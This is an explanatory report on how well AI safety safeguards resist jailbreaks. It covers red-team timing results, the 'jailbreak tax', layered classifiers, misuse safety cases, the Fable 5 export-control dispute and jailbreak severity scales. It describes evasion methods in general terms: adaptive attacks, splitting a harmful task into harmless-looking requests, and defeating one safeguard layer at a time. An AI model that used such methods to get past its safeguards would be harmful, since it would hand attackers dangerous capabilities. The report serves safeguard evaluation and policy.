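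Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders also benefit from open models' hacking skills. Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier security work. A small security team can use such a model today without approval from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone.

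Supporters of open release argue that a developer should be judged on marginal risk, meaning the harm its model adds to what attackers can already do. If an equally capable open model is already free to download, withholding another one deprives honest users of a great deal while barely hindering attackers. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss barely exceeded other open models in biology is a good argument for releasing that model on these grounds.

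The argument is weaker when developers choose the wrong comparison. A new model should be compared with what attackers can already use freely, and by that standard GLM-5.3 added a lot. It was only about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, so on ability alone it added nothing new. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to a selected group, while anyone could download GLM-5.3 and strip out its refusals.

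Small increases in risk can also add up across releases. Suppose that each of ten releases lets 5% more people carry out an attack than the one before. Each developer could truthfully say that its model made little difference, yet the number of people able to carry out the attack would have risen by 63%. A fixed limit on dangerous ability, such as OpenAI's "High" rating, guards against this because it stays the same when someone publishes a stronger model. OpenAI applied both tests to gpt-oss. The fixed limit matters most for the first open model to reach a new level, since its developer cannot argue that an earlier release already made the same ability available.

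## How well do safeguards hold against skilled testers?

A developer that hosts its model can keep the safeguards on and repair them when they fail. How long safeguards hold depends on the attacker's skill, so the most useful tests come from experienced red teams outside the company. AISI runs one such team, whose members pose as attackers, try to extract answers the developer's policy forbids, and tell the company what they found.

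### From ten minutes to seven hours

In its December 2025 trends report, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. In both tests, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the system help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

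A British government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as progress "between model generations". But AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that the same developer made both. The comparison shows how much the strongest defences had improved, but not how much a typical developer's had. With only two tests, a lucky guess by either expert could also have changed the ratio a lot.

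The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once the experts had found them. Models attacked with the universal jailbreaks AISI found generally gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards. The newer defences made jailbreaks harder to find but did little to limit what an attacker could get with one.

Biological misuse is also among the best-defended areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the AISI red team he leads needed five hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. One reason is that some classifiers cover only one kind of harm and don't screen for others. Another is that few people have an innocent need for the most dangerous biology, whereas programmers and security staff routinely ask about software flaws, so developers can block more in biology before customers complain. AISI found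 that even within a single area, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Protection also varied between companies. AISI attributed this mainly to how much effort each company had put into building and testing its defences, and to which of its systems had the best defences. Testers could get past the safeguards on a poorly defended hosted model about as quickly as those on an open-weight one.

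More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public contest. Differences in test scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't.

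### Newer tests

AISI had not listed a second trends report by late October 2026, so newer results have come out one at a time. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the red team had got hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. That is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for harmful content outside biology, which suggests defences against hacking had improved. However, the newspaper doesn't say whether the team found a universal jailbreak, so the task may have been easier than the one that took seven hours in the trends report.

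*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated attacks have since defeated some of the strongest classifiers in public use, including Anthropic's.

Outside testers had less success against Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that testers at the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. They found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. A second company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

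Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible failures. In one, Fable 5.1 found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's rules allow. In the other ten, the testers divided the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and so also allowed. Four of those ten attempts ended in a working attack, but a second, weaker model had to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to what the testers could already do, even though it answered their questions.

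These results are encouraging, but Anthropic hired both companies and published the account of their work. The public can also put in far more than 74 hours. If 1,000 people each try for an hour on launch day, that is more than 13 times as much testing. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when the US government issued an export control directive over it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

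The choice of attack can matter more than the number of attempts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used software to make hundreds of thousands of attempts on the two models, covering 7,826 harmful goals. Three other AI models then voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both Claude models resisted most of the attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, while attacks that adapted to each refusal worked best. A developer that tests only with a fixed list of old jailbreaks will therefore overestimate its safeguards.

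### A jailbroken model keeps most of its ability

A jailbreak often forces a model to decode a disguised question or play an elaborate role while it answers. This can make the answer worse, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues found that one jailbreak more than halved Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions. Such a result could give developers some reassurance, since an attacker who got past the safeguards would get poor help from the model.

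Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested whether this still holds for stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers or from people who had claimed rewards for attacking Anthropic's systems. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They measured the loss relative to the model's normal accuracy:

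relative loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when the researchers let it think for as long as possible. If both models normally answered 60% of questions correctly, Haiku would drop to about 40% and Opus to about 55%.

Much of the difference arose because Opus 4.5 could decode disguised questions that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and a model that misreads a question has little chance of answering it. On every set of questions, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore gain more from jailbreaking Opus 4.6 than from using Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

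Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to degrade a model's answers when they argue that the model is safe to release. Their evidence is good for questions that mostly test knowledge but weaker for long tasks. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 acted as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks cut its performance by 40% on average. A hacker who needs a model to carry out many steps in a row may still get substantially worse results after jailbreaking it.

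Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so the averages include many attacks that would not work in practice. But the strongest automated attack, which gets past the classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

### Why three layers may be little better than one

Suppose a system has three layers of safeguards, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, the share that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If the same attacks defeat every layer, the share is 10%, the same as with a single layer.

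Real systems probably lie somewhere in between. For example, each layer might still miss 10% of attacks overall, but with 2% of all attacks exploiting a weakness common to all three layers and the layers failing independently on the rest.

| How the failures overlap | Share of attacks that get through | Successes in 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.1% | 10 |
| 2% of attacks defeat every layer | About 2.05% | About 205 |
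| The same attacks defeat every layer | 10% | 1,000 |

In the middle case, the shared weakness accounts for 200 of the 205 successful attacks. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would stop only about five more. The developer would do better to find out what the layers have in common. For example, they may have been trained on the same collection of jailbreaks, or they may all perform poorly in the same obscure language. A universal jailbreak shows that such an overlap exists, because one method gets past every layer.

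Skilled attackers make the overlap worse because they don't choose their attacks at random. If a system reveals which layer blocked a request, an attacker may be able to work on one layer at a time and then combine the results. With three independent layers and a one-in-ten chance of getting past each, this would take about 30 tries on average, compared with about 1,000 if the attacker had to get past all three at once by luck.

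### From testing time to an estimate of risk

Even when a developer knows that a jailbreak takes seven hours, whether it should release the model also depends on who might attack, how long they would persist and how much the model would help them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine these factors in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is below a stated limit. The example is for an imaginary developer, and AISI helped to write it.

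The attackers in the example are novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts first write requests that such an attacker would need the model to answer. A red team then tries to get the answers, and the developer records how many each member has obtained after each hour of work. A grader scores the answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answers would be without safeguards).

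When red-teamers are caught, the developer tells them they would have lost an account but doesn't ban them, because bans would slow the test down. It then adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team has measured, to the time the tester spent on the attack. For example, if a tester worked for 30 hours and would have lost four accounts, at ten hours each, the attack counts as 70 hours.

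The next step is to compare this delay with the attacker's patience. Experts estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work, with no AI model and with an unprotected one. Clymer and colleagues then assume that safeguards delay an attacker without changing what the attacker asks for:

chance of success after (work + evasion time) with safeguards = chance of success after the same work without safeguards

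To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten people a year each spend 100 days on an attack and then give up. Without AI, each has a 1% chance of success. With an unprotected model, the chance is 3% after 60 days of work and 5% after 100. If getting past the safeguards takes 40 of the 100 days, only 60 are left for the attack, so the chance falls from 5% to 3%.

| Situation | Chance per attempt | Expected successes per year |
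|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1% | 0.1 |
| Model with safeguards | 3% | 0.3 |
| Model without safeguards | 5% | 0.5 |

The model adds 0.4 successes a year without safeguards and 0.2 with them, so the safeguards halve the added risk. The developer then multiplies the added successes by the damage one success would do and compares the result with its limit.

In the example, whether seven hours of expert time is enough depends on how long each jailbreak works and how easily an attacker can find the next. If a single jailbreak kept working for all 100 days, seven hours would hardly delay the project. If the developer instead fixed each jailbreak after ten days, and a novice needed 70 hours, or about nine working days, to find the next, the novice would spend nearly half the project looking for jailbreaks. But if someone else posted a new jailbreak online every week, most of that delay would disappear.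 Clymer and colleagues therefore let the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker could.

Testing has to continue after release for the same reason. In the example, the developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access so that the risk comes back down within a month of being seen to rise towards the limit. The researchers simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak and found that the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a month was quick enough. The later findings on Opus 4.6 don't undermine this example, because the researchers had already assumed that a jailbroken model would be as useful as one with no safeguards. The findings do undermine any safety case that relies on jailbroken models giving worse answers.

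Fast attacks are a bigger problem, because the example works best when an attack takes weeks or months, as making a biological weapon probably would. In AISI's simulated company network, one AI model completed an attack in just over five hours, so a response that takes a month, or even a day, would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem.

They also call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Nobody knows how many people a year would attempt such an attack, and if the true number is ten times their estimate, the risk is also ten times what they calculated. Still, writing the guesses down lets critics check them and see which ones matter most, which they can't do when a developer says only that its safeguards are strong.

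### Attack success, attacker's cost and harm prevented

People often say that a safeguard "works" when they mean one of three different things.

Attack success is the share of attempts that get past a safeguard in a test. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, is a measure of this kind. Such figures are useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard against the same attacks, but they depend on which attacks are chosen, so a developer can improve them by adding many weak jailbreaks to the test.

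One measure of a safeguard is the time, money or skill an attacker needs to get past it. AISI measures this in hours of expert work, and the research organisation FAR.AI measures it in dollars in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The effort required can rise steeply while the final success rate stays the same. AISI's experts broke both systems in the trends report, so a pass-or-fail test would have missed the 40-fold improvement. But hours of expert work don't translate directly into protection, because thousands of people can copy a jailbreak that one expert finds.

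Harm prevented is the damage that would have happened without the safeguard. It can be small even when the other two measures look excellent. If a classifier blocks every attempt but the attackers switch to an equally good open-weight model, the classifier has prevented no harm. A safeguard that misses some attempts could still prevent a lot of harm if most would-be attackers gave up after the first refusal.

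There is very little evidence of how much harm safeguards prevent. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a successful jailbreak may not indicate risk, because the test doesn't check whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Records of real misuse are not much more informative, since a short list of known cases, like Anthropic's for its Fable and Mythos models, may reflect either strong safeguards or poor detection.

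Waiting for more data won't help much in judging whether safeguards prevent the worst attacks. In the example above, safeguards cut the expected number of successful attacks from 0.5 to 0.3 a year. If the attacks happen independently, the chance of a year with none rises only from about 61% to 74%. Such a year is likely either way, so it would provide almost no evidence of whether the safeguards had helped.

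Fraud and ordinary hacking happen often enough to study. A developer could introduce a stricter classifier for some accounts a few weeks before the rest, then compare confirmed misuse in the two groups. It would also need to learn from other developers whether the people it blocked continued the misuse on their models.

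## How serious is a given jailbreak, and who decides?

In June 2026 the US government treated a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 as a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it minor. There was no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Users lost access to the model for almost three weeks because of the dispute, which also led Anthropic to propose such a scale.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

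On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing members. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about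 the hacking skills of every company's leading models.

Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon has not confirmed any of this. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

Accounts of what happened on Friday conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. People close to Anthropic said the warning came unexpectedly, in a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90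 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The government uses such letters to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this one covered any export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. US rules count giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

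According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

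Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Over the following two weeks the company worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. On June 26 the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people who should not have them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

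### The argument over Amazon's finding

At Anthropic's request, Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) says that Fable 5 had refused to check some code for security flaws but had agreed to repair it, which involves finding the same flaws. The researchers then did further work by hand to produce programs that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work that every AI model should support.

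Anthropic checked whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. It found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every other model Anthropic tried (at least eight in all), including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code that Fable 5 had produced.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They acknowledged that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that other models were too. They also argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models improved.

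Sacks replied that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. So Anthropic was rating what the jailbreak had produced, while the administration was more concerned with what the model could do if its safeguards failed completely.

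The government had some reason to be cautious on the first day, because a small gap in a safeguard can lead testers to a larger one. But later evidence favours Anthropic's view of this technique. By June 30 nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or shown that Amazon's method released the abilities that made Mythos worrying. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre and part of Lutnick's own department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

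Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which ran the comparison with other models and chose Moussouris as the reviewer. An unnamed official on the other side objected to her politics. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known flaws, and it did not acknowledge the exploit code until June 30. Even then, it described the whole episode as routine defensive work. Yet under its own rules for Fable 5, writing exploits is high-risk dual use, which the classifiers should block. The code may have been useless to anyone who already had Haiku 4.5, but a safeguard failed to stop something Anthropic designed it to stop.

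Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been half right, since the new classifier stops the reported technique almost every time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but no developer can provide them. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* If any jailbreak were enough to justify withdrawing a model, no model could stay on the market. A government that wants to act on jailbreaks therefore needs a way to separate minor ones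 from dangerous ones.

Even a perfectly accurate severity rating for Amazon's jailbreak might not have prevented the order, because officials had other worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

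### The government's power to decide

Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. At a House hearing in July, he said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job. In the exchanges S&P Global reported, he did not say what CAISI had found before the letter went out.

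Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. The Commerce Department could therefore act within a day of hearing about the jailbreak. That speed would be valuable if someone were using a jailbreak to help attack a power grid. But no outside body checked the technical case before hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, lost access to the model.

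Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research organisation LawAI, thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the underlying powers with public AI services in mind. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick published by Rep. Liccardo's office, called the order a significant new use of export controls. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules for all of them.

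Anthropic does not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wants Congress to set out the procedure in law and decisions to rest on technical facts. For now, the main framework is an executive order of June 2, which directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler expected more rules to follow, but he also reminded companies that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. Although the scheme is voluntary, a developer that stays out of it now has reason to fear an export order.

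### A public jailbreak claim that Anthropic rejected

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have broken Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said the method involved several AI agents.

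Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. The company said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also searched recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material. Anthropic publishes its models' system prompts itself.

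A trained refusal is also a safeguard, so Pliny had found a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, though apparently a minor one. Anthropic's reply combines the question of whether someone got past a safeguard with the question of how much an attacker gained by it, and the two are better kept separate. A severity scale lets a developer admit that someone got past a safeguard without conceding that the result was dangerous. SecurityWeek did not test the answers, so the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of what they contained.

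### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version at the start of July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below it, so a CJS-4 jailbreak is far more than twice as bad as a CJS-2.

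An assessor scores the jailbreak on four measures.

| Measure | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks does it work on? | A single flaw | Many kinds of target or attack |
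| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies. If it lists a hundred possible flaws and only an expert could pick out the three real ones, the score is lower because the attacker still has to provide the expertise. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak might need a very clever prompt but then do the work of an excellent hacker, or need no cleverness but produce something any beginner could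 look up.

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total sets a provisional level. The highest totals fall into CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. One of its CJS-0 examples demonstrates an attack on a website's database that is familiar from common tutorials.

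An assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has revealed something dangerous in itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known ones. The ban on lowering the level prevents a developer from reducing a high score after the calculation, but anyone could still get the same result by choosing low scores for the four measures to begin with.

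Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid or the banking system, it promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners also want a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks.

Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0 on this scale. If Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit and several other models could find the same flaws, the jailbreak added no capability. The technique was simple and soon became famous, but that would not affect the rating. An assessor who agreed with the administration could use the power to raise the level, but would have to give a reason, such as evidence that the technique could be combined with another. The draft does not specify who has that power. This would have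 been the most important detail in June, when the company and the government disagreed about almost everything.

### One flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free component that a great many programs use to record their activity. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021.

The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on what the attacker could do without it. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and it finds Log4Shell when no other tool can. The jailbreak is serious because the attacker gains a great deal. In another case, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains no capability and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

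This makes sense as a measure of what the jailbreak adds, rather than of how dangerous Log4Shell is. An attacker could still steal data today from a company that never installed the patch, without needing a jailbroken model. Readers of a CJS level therefore need to know the date of the assessment and which tools the assessor used for comparison. Without this information, another tester could not check the score, and a government could not tell whether it was out of date.

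### Scores from 0DIN and Microsoft

Anthropic's scale was not the first. 0DIN, which pays researchers for new jailbreaks, ranks them with a formula that it describes in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

Each quantity in the brackets runs from 0 to 1. "Vendors" is the share of tested AI companies whose models the jailbreak defeats, and "models" is the share of tested models it defeats. "Subjects" is the share of forbidden topics it works on, or zero if it cannot be adapted to other topics. "Quality" is the average score for how detailed and correct the answers are.

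0DIN uses five standard tests to judge a jailbreak's quality. Four are requests for help with illegal drugs, a nerve agent or anthrax, and the fifth is a request for the text of a Harry Potter book. To qualify for payment, a jailbreak must score at least 70% on the dangerous topics or 80% on the book. It must also work on at least one model from a developer other than xAI, Mistral and Cohere, whose models 0DIN considers too likely to break their own rules.

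Suppose that someone invents a jailbreak that works on all five companies tested, nine of ten models and four of five subjects, with an average quality of 70%. Its score is

10 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 8.35

Suppose also that the hacking advice it produces is no better than free tutorials. On Anthropic's scale the capability gain is zero, so this jailbreak is CJS-0. The formula does not account for what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak.

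Microsoft instead rates security flaws in AI systems by what an attacker could do to its customers. One such flaw is prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into material the model reads, such as an email. Microsoft rates this "Critical" if the attacker can steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and "Important" if the user must first click on something or take some other action. Some other ratings depend on how confidential the exposed data is.

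Microsoft does not rate the severity of harmful answers. It decides only whether a report is in scope, taking into account how detailed the answer is and whether the information is easy to find elsewhere. A jailbreak that helped someone attack a hospital could therefore get the same "in scope" label as one that produced insults.

The table compares the broad jailbreak from the example with a second invented one, which works on only one model but makes it find a critical, unknown flaw in widely used software.

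| Invented jailbreak | Anthropic's scale | 0DIN's formula | Microsoft's classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on nearly every model, but its hacking advice adds nothing to free tutorials | CJS-0 | 8.35 out of 10 | No severity rating; the hacking advice is probably out of scope |
| Works on one model and only for hacking, but finds a critical unknown flaw | An assessor may raise the level because of the flaw | At most 3.65 out of 10 | No severity rating; probably in scope |

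The figure of 3.65 assumes that the second jailbreak affects one of five companies and one of ten models, cannot be adapted to other subjects, and gives perfect answers. Under 0DIN's formula, this jailbreak would still rank far below the broad one.

Anthropic's approach is more useful to a government deciding whether to withdraw a model, because the narrow jailbreak could do much more damage. 0DIN's score better shows when many companies share a weakness. A shared weakness deserves attention even if it releases nothing dangerous today, since the same trick may still work on next year's more capable models. A developer that ignored every CJS-0 report would miss such weaknesses.

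### Objections to the scale

Anthropic proposed the scale in the same announcement that defended its handling of Amazon's jailbreak, and the scale's most powerful rule supports that defence. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models are being rated will have a credibility problem, as software makers do when they rate flaws in their own products. Outside testers already see signs of this. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, and its head, Gleave, co-wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen to reports but dispute the severity of the findings, and decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards.

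The involvement of Amazon, Microsoft and Google helps a little. Amazon reported the jailbreak that started the dispute, and Google competes with Anthropic, so neither has much reason to excuse Anthropic's mistakes. But all of them sell AI services and would suffer if governments often withdrew models, so they might agree on lenient rules for everyone. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent industry body, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers corrupted training data and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. The Resilient Cyber writer helped found that project and acknowledges being biased.

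Who applies a severity rule may matter more than who writes it, because a developer can write a fair rule and still apply it in its own favor. For capability gain, at least, an outsider can check the result by giving the same task to weaker models. Anthropic named the models it had tried after Amazon's report, which makes its claim easier to test, though a full check would also need the code and prompts from that report. Both sides would give the result more weight if CAISI or Britain's AISI ran the comparison.

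Another problem is that the shifting baseline can lower a jailbreak's score because the world has become more dangerous, even if nobody has repaired the safeguard. In June, a jailbreak that released the full abilities of Mythos 5 would have been a huge gain for attackers. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. For the skills those tests measure, the same jailbreak would then add much less, so its score would fall.

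A developer with weak safeguards can also lower the scores of jailbreaks of other developers' models. Once one company's model freely gives out a dangerous capability, a jailbreak that gets the same thing from a better-protected model gives attackers nothing new. The lower score is right for deciding whether to withdraw the protected model, since attackers would use the other one instead. But regulators who watched only the scores could miss a general decline in safeguards. They could avoid this by also tracking what anyone can get from the least protected models, and by keeping each jailbreak's original score next to its current one.

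CJS also covers only hacking. It can't rate a jailbreak that extracts help with a biological weapon, even though developers put some of their strongest safeguards in that area. Much of what Pliny posted would fall outside it as well. Extending the scale to biology would be difficult because its central measure is hard to test there. For hacking, a tester can run an exploit against a practice server, see within minutes whether it works, and then give weaker models the same task. But nobody can safely test whether a model's advice on a pathogen would have led to a weapon. An assessor would have to rely on expert opinion or written tests, and two assessors could easily disagree by a level or more.

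Finally, the score depends little on where someone is using the model. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot, where a jailbreak could be a nuisance, with an agent that has access to a company's live systems, where the same jailbreak could be a disaster. Anthropic's measures rate the technique, so each business that uses the model would have to work out its own exposure, and Resilient Cyber expects most will not bother.

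This prediction comes from experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and served as a model for Anthropic's proposal. CVSS gave software makers and their customers a common language, but many organisations then used the score alone to decide what to repair first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found this works about as well as picking flaws at random, because the score does not reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach it. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a method that considers such facts. Security teams can also use a separate score that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

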